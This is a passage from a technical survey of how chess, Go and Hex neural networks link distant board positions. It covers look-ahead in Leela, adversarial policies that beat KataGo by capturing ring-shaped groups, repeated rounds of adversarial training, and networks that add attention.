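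In the knight example, the square that mattered most in an early layer was h6, where the altered position differed. In the middle layers it was h4, the square of the future rook move, and in late layers it was g6, where the knight lands. The same sequence appeared on average across the puzzles. In layer 10 of 15 (numbered from 0), patching the third move's target square reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect among all the unrelated squares averaged 0.55.

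Information about h4 must reach g6, and Jenner and colleagues found that one attention head in layer 12, L12H12, often carries it. In almost 30 per cent of puzzles, the largest of the head's 4,096 attention weights was the one that moves information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Setting that weight to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, which is a large effect for one of Leela's roughly 1.5 million attention weights.

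Other heads follow the way pieces move. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks among the network's 360. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could help the network work out what the rook would attack from there. To test this, the researchers took the heads for the piece making the third move and blocked information from leaving that move's target square. They left open the link between the piece's starting square and its target, so the network could still consider the move itself. The puzzles tested all continued beyond the third move, and in 60 per cent of them the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect, as did blocking a random square instead.

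Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's target square. The probe starts from t, the square where the first move lands, and gives every square y on the board a score:

score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(t)) + c.

Here h(y) and h(t) are the activations on the two squares, and U and V are learned matrices that reduce each list of 768 numbers to 32. An attention head compares two squares in the same way, and the behaviour of L12H12 suggested the design. The probe reached 92 per cent accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained network.

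Patching, the attention experiments and the probe all lead to the same conclusion. The first two also show that the information affects Leela's choice of move, so they are much better evidence of a learned long-range dependency than the Hex probes. However, Jenner and colleagues do not sort the effects by the distance between squares, and in the knight example g6 and h4 are only two steps apart.

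### What training and design supplied

According to Jenner and colleagues, the tested network was trained by supervised learning on searches by an earlier Leela network, rather than on its own games. The games came from self-play, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes training targets of the same kind as AlphaZero's. So Leela's look-ahead is evidence of what a network can learn from self-play data, but this network did not influence which positions the data contained.

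Jenner and colleagues retrained the network to read only the current board, and the retrained version was as strong as the original. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* found the same look-ahead effects in the original network, which also reads the move history, so the retraining did not create them.

Leela's designers also helped it connect distant squares by including 64 extra numbers in the input for each square. These mark which other squares some piece could reach from it in one move on an empty board. The list for a1 marks a8, h8 and b3, for example, but not b4. The network therefore starts with a map of the squares that chess moves can connect, and the heads that follow piece movements can use it. The map is the same in every position, so Leela still had to learn that the connection between d4 and h4 matters in the knight example. Jenner and colleagues think the exact encoding is probably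 unimportant because the network can learn how to use it, but they did not test a network without the map.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* extends the experiments to longer sequences, including about 2,200 puzzles with seven moves. Patching the fifth move's target square affected the choice of the first move in most types of five-move puzzle. Probes predicted the seventh move's target square better on the trained network than on an untrained one, but their accuracy was low, so seven moves appears to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

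The results depended heavily on the type of puzzle. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the square where the first move had landed and the third move went elsewhere, as in the knight example. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. Jenner and colleagues had already noticed weaker effects when the first two moves landed on different squares. The first two moves shared a square in 83 per cent of the puzzles they selected, compared with 47 per cent of the original set, so their selection favoured puzzles with stronger effects. L12H12 therefore seems to be a mechanism for particular tactics, especially sacrifices, rather than the network's general method for connecting distant squares.

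Probes found information about where the opponent's moves, the second and fourth, would land, but patching those squares had no significant direct effect when they differed from the player's own target squares. Decoding this information therefore doesn't show that the network uses it. The network may not use it, or may use it in a way that changing one square doesn't reveal.

Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line of play in each puzzle. The later study also used 609 puzzles in which Leela gave about half the probability to each of two good first moves. Changing the activations on the third move's square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. This suggests that Leela compares the two lines. The study leaves open whether it works them out step by step or recognises patterns that contain several moves. In both cases, its choice depends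 on information about other squares, but a network that relies on familiar patterns would be more likely to fail in unusual positions.

### Finding the right move and rejecting it

A network can also rank the correct move first at an earlier layer but not in its final output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* tests for this in Leela by sending each layer's activations directly to the policy output, skipping the later layers. It found this pattern in 8,648 difficult puzzles, which it calls forgotten puzzles. To make sure that Leela could follow the rest of the solution, the paper selected only puzzles where Leela gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 per cent once the earlier moves had been played.

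Look-ahead was still present in these failures. A probe found the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, against 90 per cent in puzzles Leela solved, and cutting the single connection in L12H12 had a similar effect to before. That connection also helped to produce the correct answer at the earlier layer. In puzzles with clear evidence of look-ahead where the correct move ranked first just before the last layer, cutting the connection displaced that move in 29.9 per cent of cases. Cutting the matching connection in a second head as well raised this to 44.4 per cent. By comparison, cutting all the other connections in the first head displaced the move in only 9.8 per cent. The first two percentages are minimum estimates of how often the answer depends on look-ahead, because the information may also travel by other routes.

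The last layers seem to reject many of these moves because of a bias towards safe play. About 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent Leela chose a quiet move instead. When the researchers adjusted the activations to reduce the weight Leela gives to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more with the same adjustment but failed 129 that it had previously solved, so the bias towards safe play helps in some positions.

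When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93 per cent of its visits on the correct move. If these positions had occurred in training, the target would have put almost all its weight on that move, teaching the network to choose it. They probably did not occur, and the network applied a preference that works in ordinary games to positions where it was wrong.

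Some errors in the Hex distant-cell problems could have a similar cause, if a network detected the distant stone but gave more weight to something else.

### A distant pawn that should not matter

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies a newer Leela network called BT4. The researchers approximated its layers with many simpler units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as the squares a bishop can reach. The researchers could then switch off individual features and trace the effects on later features and on the final move.

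In the main example, White's queen can capture on h7 with immediate checkmate, protected by a bishop four diagonal steps away on d3. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8 per cent, below the 35.8 per cent it gives a pawn capture. Three attention features carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Cutting those connections lowered the probability of the checkmate to 23.4 per cent, and subtracting the features' effects more strongly lowered it to 0.7 per cent. Another feature marks the squares that Black's rook on f7 defends. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended that square, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3 per cent.

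The most surprising influence came from White's own pawn on g2. The checkmate works with or without the pawn, yet removing it raised the probability of the winning move from 28.8 to 91.7 per cent. Switching off only the feature that detects the pawn had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues think the pawn makes the network give too much weight to defence. The network connects distant squares but gives one of those connections far too much weight. Tests that only check whether a network responds to a relevant distant piece would miss this error.

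The example is a single position, and the features approximate what the network computes. In another case, Lin and colleagues recovered the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had reported, along with more of the steps leading to the move.

### Human concepts and ordinary positions

The Hex probes could find only concepts that people had already named, such as bridges and ladders, so they would miss any unnamed long-range relationship that a network represents. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) avoids this problem by extracting concepts from AlphaZero's chess network without human labels. The researchers kept concepts that they could teach to another AI agent and that were new compared with human games, then gave four leading grandmasters puzzles based on them. The search was still limited to concepts that a linear combination of activations can represent. Lin and colleagues'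 features don't depend on human labels either, but researchers have to work out what each one means, and some remain hard to interpret.

The evidence for look-ahead comes mostly from selected puzzles. Jenner and colleagues chose difficult positions with one clear solution, and they do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. The broader set of 10,000 puzzles also consists of positions with a single clear winning line, which most positions in a game do not have.

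Lin and colleagues also studied positions from ordinary games. They compared the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's two preferred moves and found an average overlap of about 7 per cent, compared with 0.17 per cent for randomly chosen features. The network therefore evaluates different moves largely separately. In later layers, the influential features became concentrated on the squares where the chosen move starts and ends, which are the squares the policy output reads. These measurements show how the network combines information in ordinary positions, but not how often that information concerns a future move.

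## Ring-shaped groups in Go: a failure that self-play did not remove

KataGo is far stronger than any human player, yet it can lose dozens of stones that a beginner would have saved. This happens when its stones form a ring around some of the opponent's. Such rings are rare in self-play, and nobody had exploited the weakness systematically until researchers trained another program solely to beat KataGo.

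### How a ring lives or dies

An eye is an empty point enclosed by a string's own stones. The opponent can't fill it while the string has another liberty, because the new stone would have no liberties. A string with two eyes always has another liberty, so the opponent can never capture it. A string without two eyes can still survive by joining a safe string or by capturing some of the surrounding stones.

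A cyclic group forms a closed loop, usually with enemy stones inside. Suppose Black holds the 16 points on the border of the square from D4 to H8. White holds eight of the nine points inside, leaving only E5 empty, and safe white stones fill every adjacent point outside the ring. Whoever plays E5 first wins the fight. White would capture all 16 black stones, while Black would capture the eight white stones inside and have plenty of room for two eyes.

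Now suppose J8, just outside the upper right corner of the ring, is empty. White gains nothing by playing E5, because the ring would still have a liberty at J8 while the white stones inside would have none. If White fills J8 instead, Black captures the white stones inside by playing E5. White's threat at the lower left therefore depends on a point on the opposite side of the ring.

Eyes can have the same kind of dependency. Suppose an empty point is the only link between two black strings. White can fill one string's other liberties, and Black then has to fill the eye to save that string, so Go players call the eye false. But in a ring, the two strings may meet again at a second empty point on the far side. Even after White fills every other liberty, each string still has both points. White can't fill either one, so the whole group is safe. Either point looks like a false eye when examined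 alone, so judging it correctly requires following the group all the way around.

### An adversary trained against KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues froze the strongest KataGo network of the time and trained a new network to beat it. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights. Its training loop resembled AlphaZero's, except that it played against KataGo instead of itself, learning only from its own turns, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The search therefore looks for positions in which KataGo in particular goes wrong, whereas AlphaZero's search assumes an equally strong opponent.

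The adversary started from random weights and would have lost almost every game against the full program. The researchers therefore trained it first against an early KataGo network without search, then against later networks with more search as the adversary's win rate rose.

Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing when the computer scoring rules gave the adversary more points. It stopped working once KataGo searched 32 positions per move. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a second adversary, which won by capturing ring-shaped groups. Training it took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo's network.

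| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

KataGo used the passing rule in the first two matches. Without it, KataGo did slightly worse at 4,096 visits, losing 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware, while the adversary used only 600 visits. The adversary won only on boards of 12×12 or larger, the sizes on which it set up a ring.

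The adversary plays weakly against anyone else. A Go novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level, after more than 2,300 games on the public server KGS. It therefore wins by exploiting a specific error rather than by playing better Go.

### How the adversary wins

In one game that the researchers analysed, the adversary played White and made poor moves from the start. KataGo's estimated chance of winning rose above 90 per cent before move 10. At move 20 White began to build a small, dead-looking group in one quarter of the board. White then played mostly near the edges and left the centre to KataGo.

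From move 74, White used the apparently dead stones to help surround Black. Over more than a hundred moves, Black's stones formed a ring around the small white group, while other white stones closed in from outside. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before White's move 189, and the team's Go expert thought someone with a few months' experience might have found the necessary moves. In such games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

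The researchers did not know about this weakness in advance. After 220 million training steps, the adversary was attacking large groups that had few liberties and were surrounded by ko fights and stones KataGo could capture, but only some of these groups were rings. These attacks beat KataGo's network without search but almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. By 270 million steps, most of the attacks used rings. Towards 500 million, the adversary learned to set its traps further ahead, and only then did it start to beat KataGo with search consistently.

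### Why search does not solve the problem

KataGo's search evaluates positions with the same network that wrongly rates the ring as safe, so it may spend few visits on the relevant moves. It usually detects the danger only when it reads far enough ahead for the capture to become obvious. Leela Zero's search had similar trouble with long ladders.

The adversary exploits this. In 25 of its wins against KataGo with 1,600 visits, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. In 25 wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. The second set of wins came from a later version of the adversary, which had trained against more search and probably learned to set longer traps.

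More search helps, but it doesn't always correct the mistake. Wang and colleagues took ten decisive positions in which KataGo had chosen a losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. They then tried five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move. Even with a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five. Because these five came from lost games, they don't show how often such a large search would fail, but they suggest that faster computers alone won't remove the weakness.

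### Other programs and human attackers

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, and its search still predicted KataGo's moves when it faced other programs. Even so, it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo with 80,000. These win rates are low, but a beginner would normally win none of these games. The result suggests that separately trained networks share some version of the error.

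Human players have provided better evidence. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a leading KataGo bot on KGS and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other players reproduced the attack against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, a program whose code is not public.

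Pelrine built a small group for the program to surround, enclosed the surrounding stones, and made their capture certain before the program responded to the threat. Because a person can apply this plan in many games, the weakness can't depend on one exact sequence of moves or one exact whole-board position.

### Closed and broken rings inside the network

Wang and colleagues also constructed pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a closed ring and the other with a gap in the ring. They recoloured or moved one or two stones without changing which groups could be captured, who was winning or what the best move was. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently.

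In the Go pairs, the correct evaluation was the same whether or not the ring was closed, but KataGo's evaluation changed. This is the opposite of the error in Keller and colleagues' distant-cell problems in Hex, where the correct move changed and the convolutional networks often failed to respond.

The researchers compared KataGo's activations on the two positions in each pair, without search. In layer 26 of the 40-block network, a few channels differed across the entire board, and no earlier layer showed a comparable difference. The same channels stood out in a hand-built position, a position from a real game and, more faintly, a position where the ring was safe. They behaved normally in a control pair, where the ring already had a gap and moving one stone didn't affect it.

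On the same ring, KataGo's original network and a later version trained on ring positions differed most noticeably in the channels that had distinguished closed rings from broken ones. However, the two networks already differed markedly by layers 21 and 22, so the error may begin before layer 26. The researchers did not change the channels' activations to see whether KataGo's judgement improved, so their results suggest where to look for the cause but do not show that these channels produce the error.

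### Possible explanations

Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network counts the same liberties more than once. A network could estimate a long string's liberties by passing a running count from stone to stone. This works on an open chain because the count eventually reaches the end. On a ring the count returns to where it started, and nothing marks those liberties as already included, so they can be added again. The network might then estimate eight or twelve liberties for a ring that has four, and rate it as very safe.

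This explanation fits KataGo's overconfidence and its different reactions to closed and broken rings, but Wang and colleagues did not test it directly. A probe could test it: if Wu is right, one trained to predict the number of liberties on open strings should overestimate the number on rings. KataGo's input marks strings with one, two or three liberties, so any overcounting should matter most while a ring has more than three. That could explain why KataGo often detects the danger so late.

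Another possibility is that convolution leads the network to learn a local method for judging groups, which fails on large rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training a version of KataGo with a vision transformer, which also lost to ring attacks. ResTNet, the hybrid network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, was more robust but still vulnerable. Convolution therefore can't be the only cause. Limited reach is not a good explanation either, since KataGo's 40 blocks can carry information across the board several times over.

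Network size is probably not the main obstacle, because the adversary's network has only six blocks and still learned enough about rings to win almost every game. But it may have learned only about the kinds of ring it builds, and the researchers suspect it sometimes misjudges them too.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the later attacks, Wu also wrote that self-play explores ordinary fights between large groups reasonably well but produces too few rings for the network to learn them. Tseng and colleagues suggest a related problem, which is that both players in self-play share the same network. If it evaluates rings as safe, neither player will try to capture one, and the mistake never gets corrected. The obvious test would be to train KataGo against a varied population of opponents, but the researchers did not do this.

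Ordinary self-play can make the weakness worse. In one experiment, successive versions of a ten-block convolutional network trained from scratch became more vulnerable to the original adversary's attack as they got stronger at Go.

### Adding rings to KataGo's training

From December 2022, about 0.08 per cent of the self-play games in KataGo's training run started from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. Wu chose the positions by hand from the adversary's games and spent hours adding contrasting examples. Some varied the number of liberties a group had, and others varied the number of its eyes that looked false but were real. As online players found more kinds of ring, Wu added those too, and the share of games started this way rose to a few tenths of a per cent.

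The new training largely stopped the original attack. Against the May 2023 network, the original adversary won 5.9 per cent of 2,000 games when KataGo played without search and none of 400 when KataGo searched with 1,600 visits. The researchers then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it began to win again. Tseng and colleagues repeated this with later versions of KataGo.

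| KataGo network | Adversary | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no ring training | Original | 97% | 72% at 10,000,000 |
| May 2023 | Original with further training | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | May 2023 adversary with further training | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | May 2023 adversary with further training | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

The adversaries had different amounts of training and found different rings, so the rates are not evidence that KataGo became easier to beat after May 2023. The adversary that beat the December 2023 network nearly always built the same shape inside the ring. In February 2024, Wu added positions from that adversary's games to KataGo's training. The adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65 per cent against the December network to 3 per cent against the May 2024 network.

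The next adversary built a larger, longer ring and won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 network even at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also tried it against the older December network at the same number of visits. It won 35 per cent of those games, more than the 27 per cent won by the adversary trained against that network. So the December network was already vulnerable to the larger ring, and a year of training on other rings had not fixed this.

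KataGo also has weaknesses that don't involve rings. Another adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91 per cent of games at 512 visits by inducing it to give away two stones. KataGo played as if it could recapture, but the rule against repeating positions prevented it. The error becomes apparent within a few moves, and more search soon fixed it. The larger ring attack worked much better against search.

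### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's official training used a few ring positions because its main purpose was to produce a strong player. Tseng and colleagues put much more emphasis on defence. They trained the June 2022 network against the original adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved network, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each defence stage, 18 per cent of the games were against the latest adversary and the rest were ordinary self-play. The defending network stopped training when its win rate levelled off.

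Each new network quickly learned to beat the adversary it was training against, winning more than 95 per cent of games with 256 visits. It still beat earlier adversaries, probably because their games remained in its training data. After the ninth defence stage, the researchers trained the adversary once more, and it beat the final network in 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536.

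All the adversaries in these rounds captured rings, but the group inside the ring differed. In the second round, the adversary made this group very large. In the fourth through sixth rounds, it used a small group near territory it had already claimed. The seventh and eighth adversaries built ko fights into the inside group. The ninth used a small diamond of stones, which the defending network surrounded with a square.

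A human player could defend against all of these attacks the same way, by capturing the stones inside the ring before losing the ring itself. Tseng and colleagues judge that an amateur would find the right move almost every time, since the inside group has few liberties and cannot escape. The defending networks had trained on thousands of similar captures but still failed when the inside group changed.

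### Does training on one ring help with another?

New shapes kept succeeding against the network, which suggests that it learned something narrower than how to follow a ring and count each liberty once. If it had learned that, the arrangement of stones inside the ring should have made little difference. Facebook AI suspected the same problem with ladders, where each extra length might need its own training. The evidence is better for rings, because Tseng and colleagues trained networks on some shapes and then found others that still beat them.

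Some of what the networks learned about one shape transferred to others. Over the first four rounds, they became steadily better against the adversary that had beaten KataGo's December 2023 network, although they had never trained against its type of ring. Later networks did not improve further, and the final one lost about 5 per cent of its games to this adversary.

There was less transfer in the other direction. The ninth-round adversary had never trained against KataGo's official December 2023 network, but it beat that network in 66 per cent of games at 256 visits and 36 per cent at 4,096. The official network had trained for a year on hand-chosen rings, but this had not prepared it for the shape the adversary used, a small diamond inside a square.

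Losses to an adversary can make a network seem to have learned less than it has, because the adversary needs to find only one weakness. A network might judge 95 per cent of possible rings correctly and still lose most games to an opponent that keeps building the other 5 per cent. A fixed test set would give a better estimate of how well the learning generalises. It could vary the ring's size, position, liberties and inside stones separately, and keep some combinations out of training. It could also include pairs of positions in which a single distant liberty decides whether the ring survives, to test whether the network uses information from the whole ring.

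The nine rounds did make some attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries that had not faced the intermediate networks. These won 81 and 91 per cent of games against the final network at 512 visits, but only 4 and 5 per cent at 4,096. Both then stopped improving in training, although the ninth-round adversary's results show that better attacks existed. Across the nine rounds, the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defence, so a way to find new rings with less computation might let a network train against many more of them.

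### Normal play and newer networks

For most players, KataGo's difficulty with rings matters little. Rings rarely appear unless an opponent is trying to build one, so it makes sense for self-play training to concentrate on more common positions. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 network is stronger than the best human players with only 64 visits per move. Their own nine-round network was about 107 Elo points weaker than the original KataGo network at 4,096 visits, a modest loss that left it far above human level.

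The later attacks can also be difficult for people to copy. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network with the narrow ring, even though KataGo used only 512 visits. The larger ring worked on the third attempt against the same network with 4,096 visits. The difficulty depends heavily on the shape, and attackers can choose the easiest one.

The May 2024 network seems to be the latest with published results against ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger network design that KataGo was introducing that month. KataGo's training site lists several stronger networks since then, including one from March 2026 and a larger one from April 2026. Its ratings come from games between KataGo networks, which would reveal little about rings if both players avoid attacking them. The newer networks may handle rings better, but testing them only against the old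 adversaries would not show whether they do, because the May 2024 network also beat the old adversaries before a new one attacked with a larger ring.

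## Adding attention to Go and Hex networks

KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all used convolutional networks when they misjudged rings or ladders. If convolution causes these errors, a network with attention, which links distant points directly, should make fewer of them. Two studies have tested this, and their results seem to conflict. In one, a network that mixed convolution with attention lost to a known ring attack about a third as often as a purely convolutional network. In the other, a network that used attention instead of convolution lost most of its games to an adversary trained against it.

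### What global pooling fixed

KataGo's global pooling, which gives every point a summary of the whole board, was an earlier remedy. Wu measured its benefit by training a version with pooling removed from the residual blocks and most of the policy output. After about two days of training, this version was rated 1,153 Elo and the full version 1,329, so the full version would be expected to win about 73 per cent of games between them. Wu tested six components by removing them one at a time, and only the loss of the ownership and score predictions made a larger difference.

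Pooling could improve play without helping the network relate distant stones. Wu points out that strong players choose simple moves when they are ahead and look for complications when they are behind. To do the same, a network needs a rough estimate of the overall score available at every point on the board, and an average over the board can supply it. A ring is harder to judge because whether it is captured depends on which points around that particular string are empty, and pooling discards location.

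KataGo had pooling layers throughout the ring attacks, so pooling alone was not enough to prevent them. It may even have helped spread the error. When Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations for closed and broken rings, a few channels differed across the entire board, which is the pattern a pooling layer would produce.

### Mixing convolution and attention

Attention can carry information across the board without losing its location. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju and colleagues build a network called ResTNet from residual blocks and transformer blocks. Each residual block has two convolutions, as in AlphaZero. Each transformer block has four attention heads and uses the relative position of any two points. Every board point is a separate token with 256 numbers, so the network can switch between the two kinds of block without losing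 the position of a stone.

To find a good arrangement of residual (R) and transformer (T) blocks, Ju and colleagues trained eleven six-block networks on 9×9 Go. Each learned from a million self-play games, with 64 simulations per move, and then played 2,000 games against four KataGo networks, with two seconds per move. The table shows nine of them.

| Order of blocks | Milliseconds per evaluation | Win rate against KataGo |
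|---|---|---|
| RRRRRR | 3.1 | 54.6% |
| RRRRRT | 3.7 | 56.0% |
| RRTRRT | 4.6 | 60.8% |
| RTRRRT | 4.6 | 54.4% |
| RRRRTT | 4.2 | 51.8% |
| RRRTRT | 4.6 | 49.1% |
| TRRRRT | 4.6 | 43.9% |
| TTTTTT | 8.1 | 39.9% |
| RTTTTT | 6.3 | 31.2% |

The two-second time limit puts networks with attention at a disadvantage because they evaluate positions more slowly. If evaluation takes up nearly all of that time, the all-transformer network evaluates only about 38 per cent as many positions as the all-convolution network, which partly explains its poor result. RRTRRT won more games than the all-convolution network even though it could evaluate only about two thirds as many positions.

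Five of the networks have four residual blocks and two transformer blocks, and their results range from 43.9 to 60.8 per cent. So the order of the blocks seems to matter more than whether the network has attention. Ju and colleagues suggest that a network should extract local patterns before it combines them across the board, which would explain why TRRRRT did badly. They also attribute the weakness of the transformer-heavy networks to too little convolution. But RTTTTT did much worse than TTTTTT, even though it has more convolution and is faster. The results may vary a lot from one training run to the next. The published margins of about two percentage points cover only chance in the test games, not variation between training runs.

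The four KataGo opponents also differed in strength by about 2,400 Elo from weakest to strongest. A network could gain six points in the average by doing better against only one of them.

A 9×9 board is a poor test for long-range errors because opposite corners are only eight steps apart. The twelve convolutions in six residual blocks already reach further than that, so the attention in RRTRRT did not add the ability to connect the two sides of the board.

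### The result in Hex

Ju and colleagues then used the same repeating pattern on 19×19 Hex, again training by self-play. After 500,000 training games with 32 simulations per move, ResTNet won 58.0 per cent of its games against MoHex, and an all-convolution network won 50.4 per cent. Each win rate has a margin of error of over four percentage points, but the difference is still unlikely to be chance.

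The paper gives the size of these networks as ten residual blocks in one place and six in another, and the meaning of the result depends on which is correct. Ten blocks contain 20 convolutions, enough to cover the 18 steps between opposite corners, so both networks could combine information from the whole board and attention would only have made this easier. Six blocks contain only 12 convolutions, so attention would have given ResTNet a connection between opposite corners that the other network's blocks lacked.

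The additional wins against MoHex could also come from better local play or better openings. Ju and colleagues did not try ResTNet on Keller and colleagues' distant-cell problems. Those problems would test long-range play directly, because ResTNet, unlike the graph network, receives every stone of the chain.

### Rings

For 19×19 Go, Ju and colleagues saved computing time by training two networks on a million games by strong amateurs on the Tygem server, rather than on self-play games. One network had ten residual blocks, and the other was a ResTNet with ten blocks in the order RRRTRRTRRT. Against four KataGo networks of similar size, with five seconds per move, the residual network won 53.6 per cent of games and ResTNet won 60.9 per cent.

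The ring tests start from 24 games that Wang and colleagues' adversary played against KataGo. In the first test, both networks had an extra output that predicted who would own each point at the end of the game, from −1 for White to 1 for Black. Ju and colleagues compared these predictions with the true owners in positions near the end of each game. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for ResTNet.

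If White will capture a stone and the network predicts with full confidence that Black will keep it, the error is (1 − (−1))² = 4. If the network outputs 0, favoring neither outcome, the error is 1. The convolutional network's error was above 3.5 in 11 of the 24 games, so in those it predicted the wrong outcome with almost full confidence. ResTNet did better in 20 of the 24 games, and in three of the other four both networks were nearly perfect. Yet ResTNet's average error of 1.07 is slightly worse than a network would get by outputting 0 everywhere. Its error on the rings was below 0.12 in five games but above 1 in eleven others.

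In the second test, each network played 720 games against the adversary, 30 from each of the 24 openings. Each game began with a ring already on the board, which the network had to save. The convolutional network lost 70.4 per cent of its games and ResTNet lost 23.9 per cent. The 30 games from one opening are probably much alike, so the published margins of error, about three percentage points, are too narrow. But ResTNet lost less often in every opening, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With ResTNet, the loss rate fell from 70 per cent to zero in one opening but only from 20 to 17 per cent in another.

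Judging a ring at the end of a game is easier than saving it earlier. The convolutional network's ownership error in game 24 was only 0.001, but the network lost 93 per cent of its games from opening 24, which presumably comes from the same game.

The adversary had trained against KataGo and had never played either network. The comparison between the two is therefore fair, but 23.9 per cent is a poor estimate of how often ResTNet would lose to an adversary trained against it. KataGo's May 2023 network, for example, had learned to beat the same adversary but began to lose again after the adversary trained further.

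### Ladders

Ju and colleagues tested ladder reading with a probe, whereas ELF OpenGo's ladder test counted mistaken moves. They collected about 1.66 million ladders from the Tygem games, half of which the defender could escape. They froze each network, trained a new output (the probe) to predict whether the defender escapes, and tested it on 166,500 other ladders. The probe was right on 59.2 per cent of these with the convolutional network and 80.0 per cent with ResTNet.

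The probe's target was 1 for an escape and −1 for a capture. Ju and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it was above 0.5 for an escape or below −0.5 for a capture. A probe that always answered 0 would therefore score nothing, rather than the 50 per cent it would get by always giving the same confident answer. The convolutional network's score of 59.2 per cent does not mean that it was barely better than guessing, because a probe that was unsure about a third of the ladders and right on 89 per cent of the rest would score almost exactly the same. Some of ResTNet's advantage could then be greater confidence rather than better reading. Ju and colleagues do not report the share of unsure answers, which would settle this.

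The paper also doesn't include an untrained network for comparison. Even with random weights, a transformer block mixes information from all over the board into every point, which might make a distant ladder breaker easier for the probe to find. The improvement therefore shows that information about ladders is more accessible in ResTNet, but not how much of it the network learned from the games.

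Learning from human games is a further complication, because lightvector's convolutional networks also learned little about long ladders from such games. Attention seems to have helped ResTNet learn more from a training signal that was weak for both networks.

### Attention maps

Ju and colleagues also examined attention maps, which show how much weight a head gives to every other point on the board from one chosen point. In one Go position, a head concentrated on white stones that would survive to the end of the game, although they were scattered across the board. In another, three black stones could escape through a sequence of moves that joined them to a distant black stone, and a head gave high weight to all four. In a 19×19 Hex position, a head gave high weight to the black stones needed for a winning connection but not to the others. Another head seemed to mark virtual connections,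 which are sets of cells that let a player join two groups even if the opponent moves first.

These striking pictures are selected examples. The network has three transformer blocks of four heads each, and each head produces one map for each of the 361 points, which makes 4,332 maps for every position. Some of them will resemble a Go concept by chance. A better test would choose a head using one set of positions and then measure how reliably it marks surviving stones in a different set.

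High attention also doesn't prove that the information affects the move. One could test this by cutting the link to the distant black stone in the Go example, as Jenner and colleagues did with single attention weights in chess.

### A Go program without convolutional blocks

Tseng and colleagues replaced all of KataGo's convolutional blocks with a vision transformer, a design that applies attention to patches of an image. Their network treats each 2×2 patch of the board as one token, so a 19×19 board, padded to 20×20, becomes 100 tokens. They kept KataGo's output layers and its input, including the ladder and liberty features.

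The network learned through self-play. It started with four layers and grew to eight, then sixteen. After each increase, it first trained on games played by the smaller network. Training would have taken about 563 days on a single V100 GPU, excluding time lost to an inefficient setting. This is less than 3 per cent of the computation used for KataGo's June 2022 network.

It still became a very strong player, though it needed a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues estimate its rating at 3,863 with 32,768 visits per move, just below the highest rating any human had reached, and at 3,974 with 65,536 visits. It ranked ninth on the KGS server and won two of three games against professionals.

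The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5 per cent of games against the transformer program at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new program, and it won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. This extra training took about 409 processor-days, nearly three quarters of what the program's own training had taken. Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten KataGo by hand, also beat the transformer program with a ring, and found this attack the easiest of the later ones to carry out.

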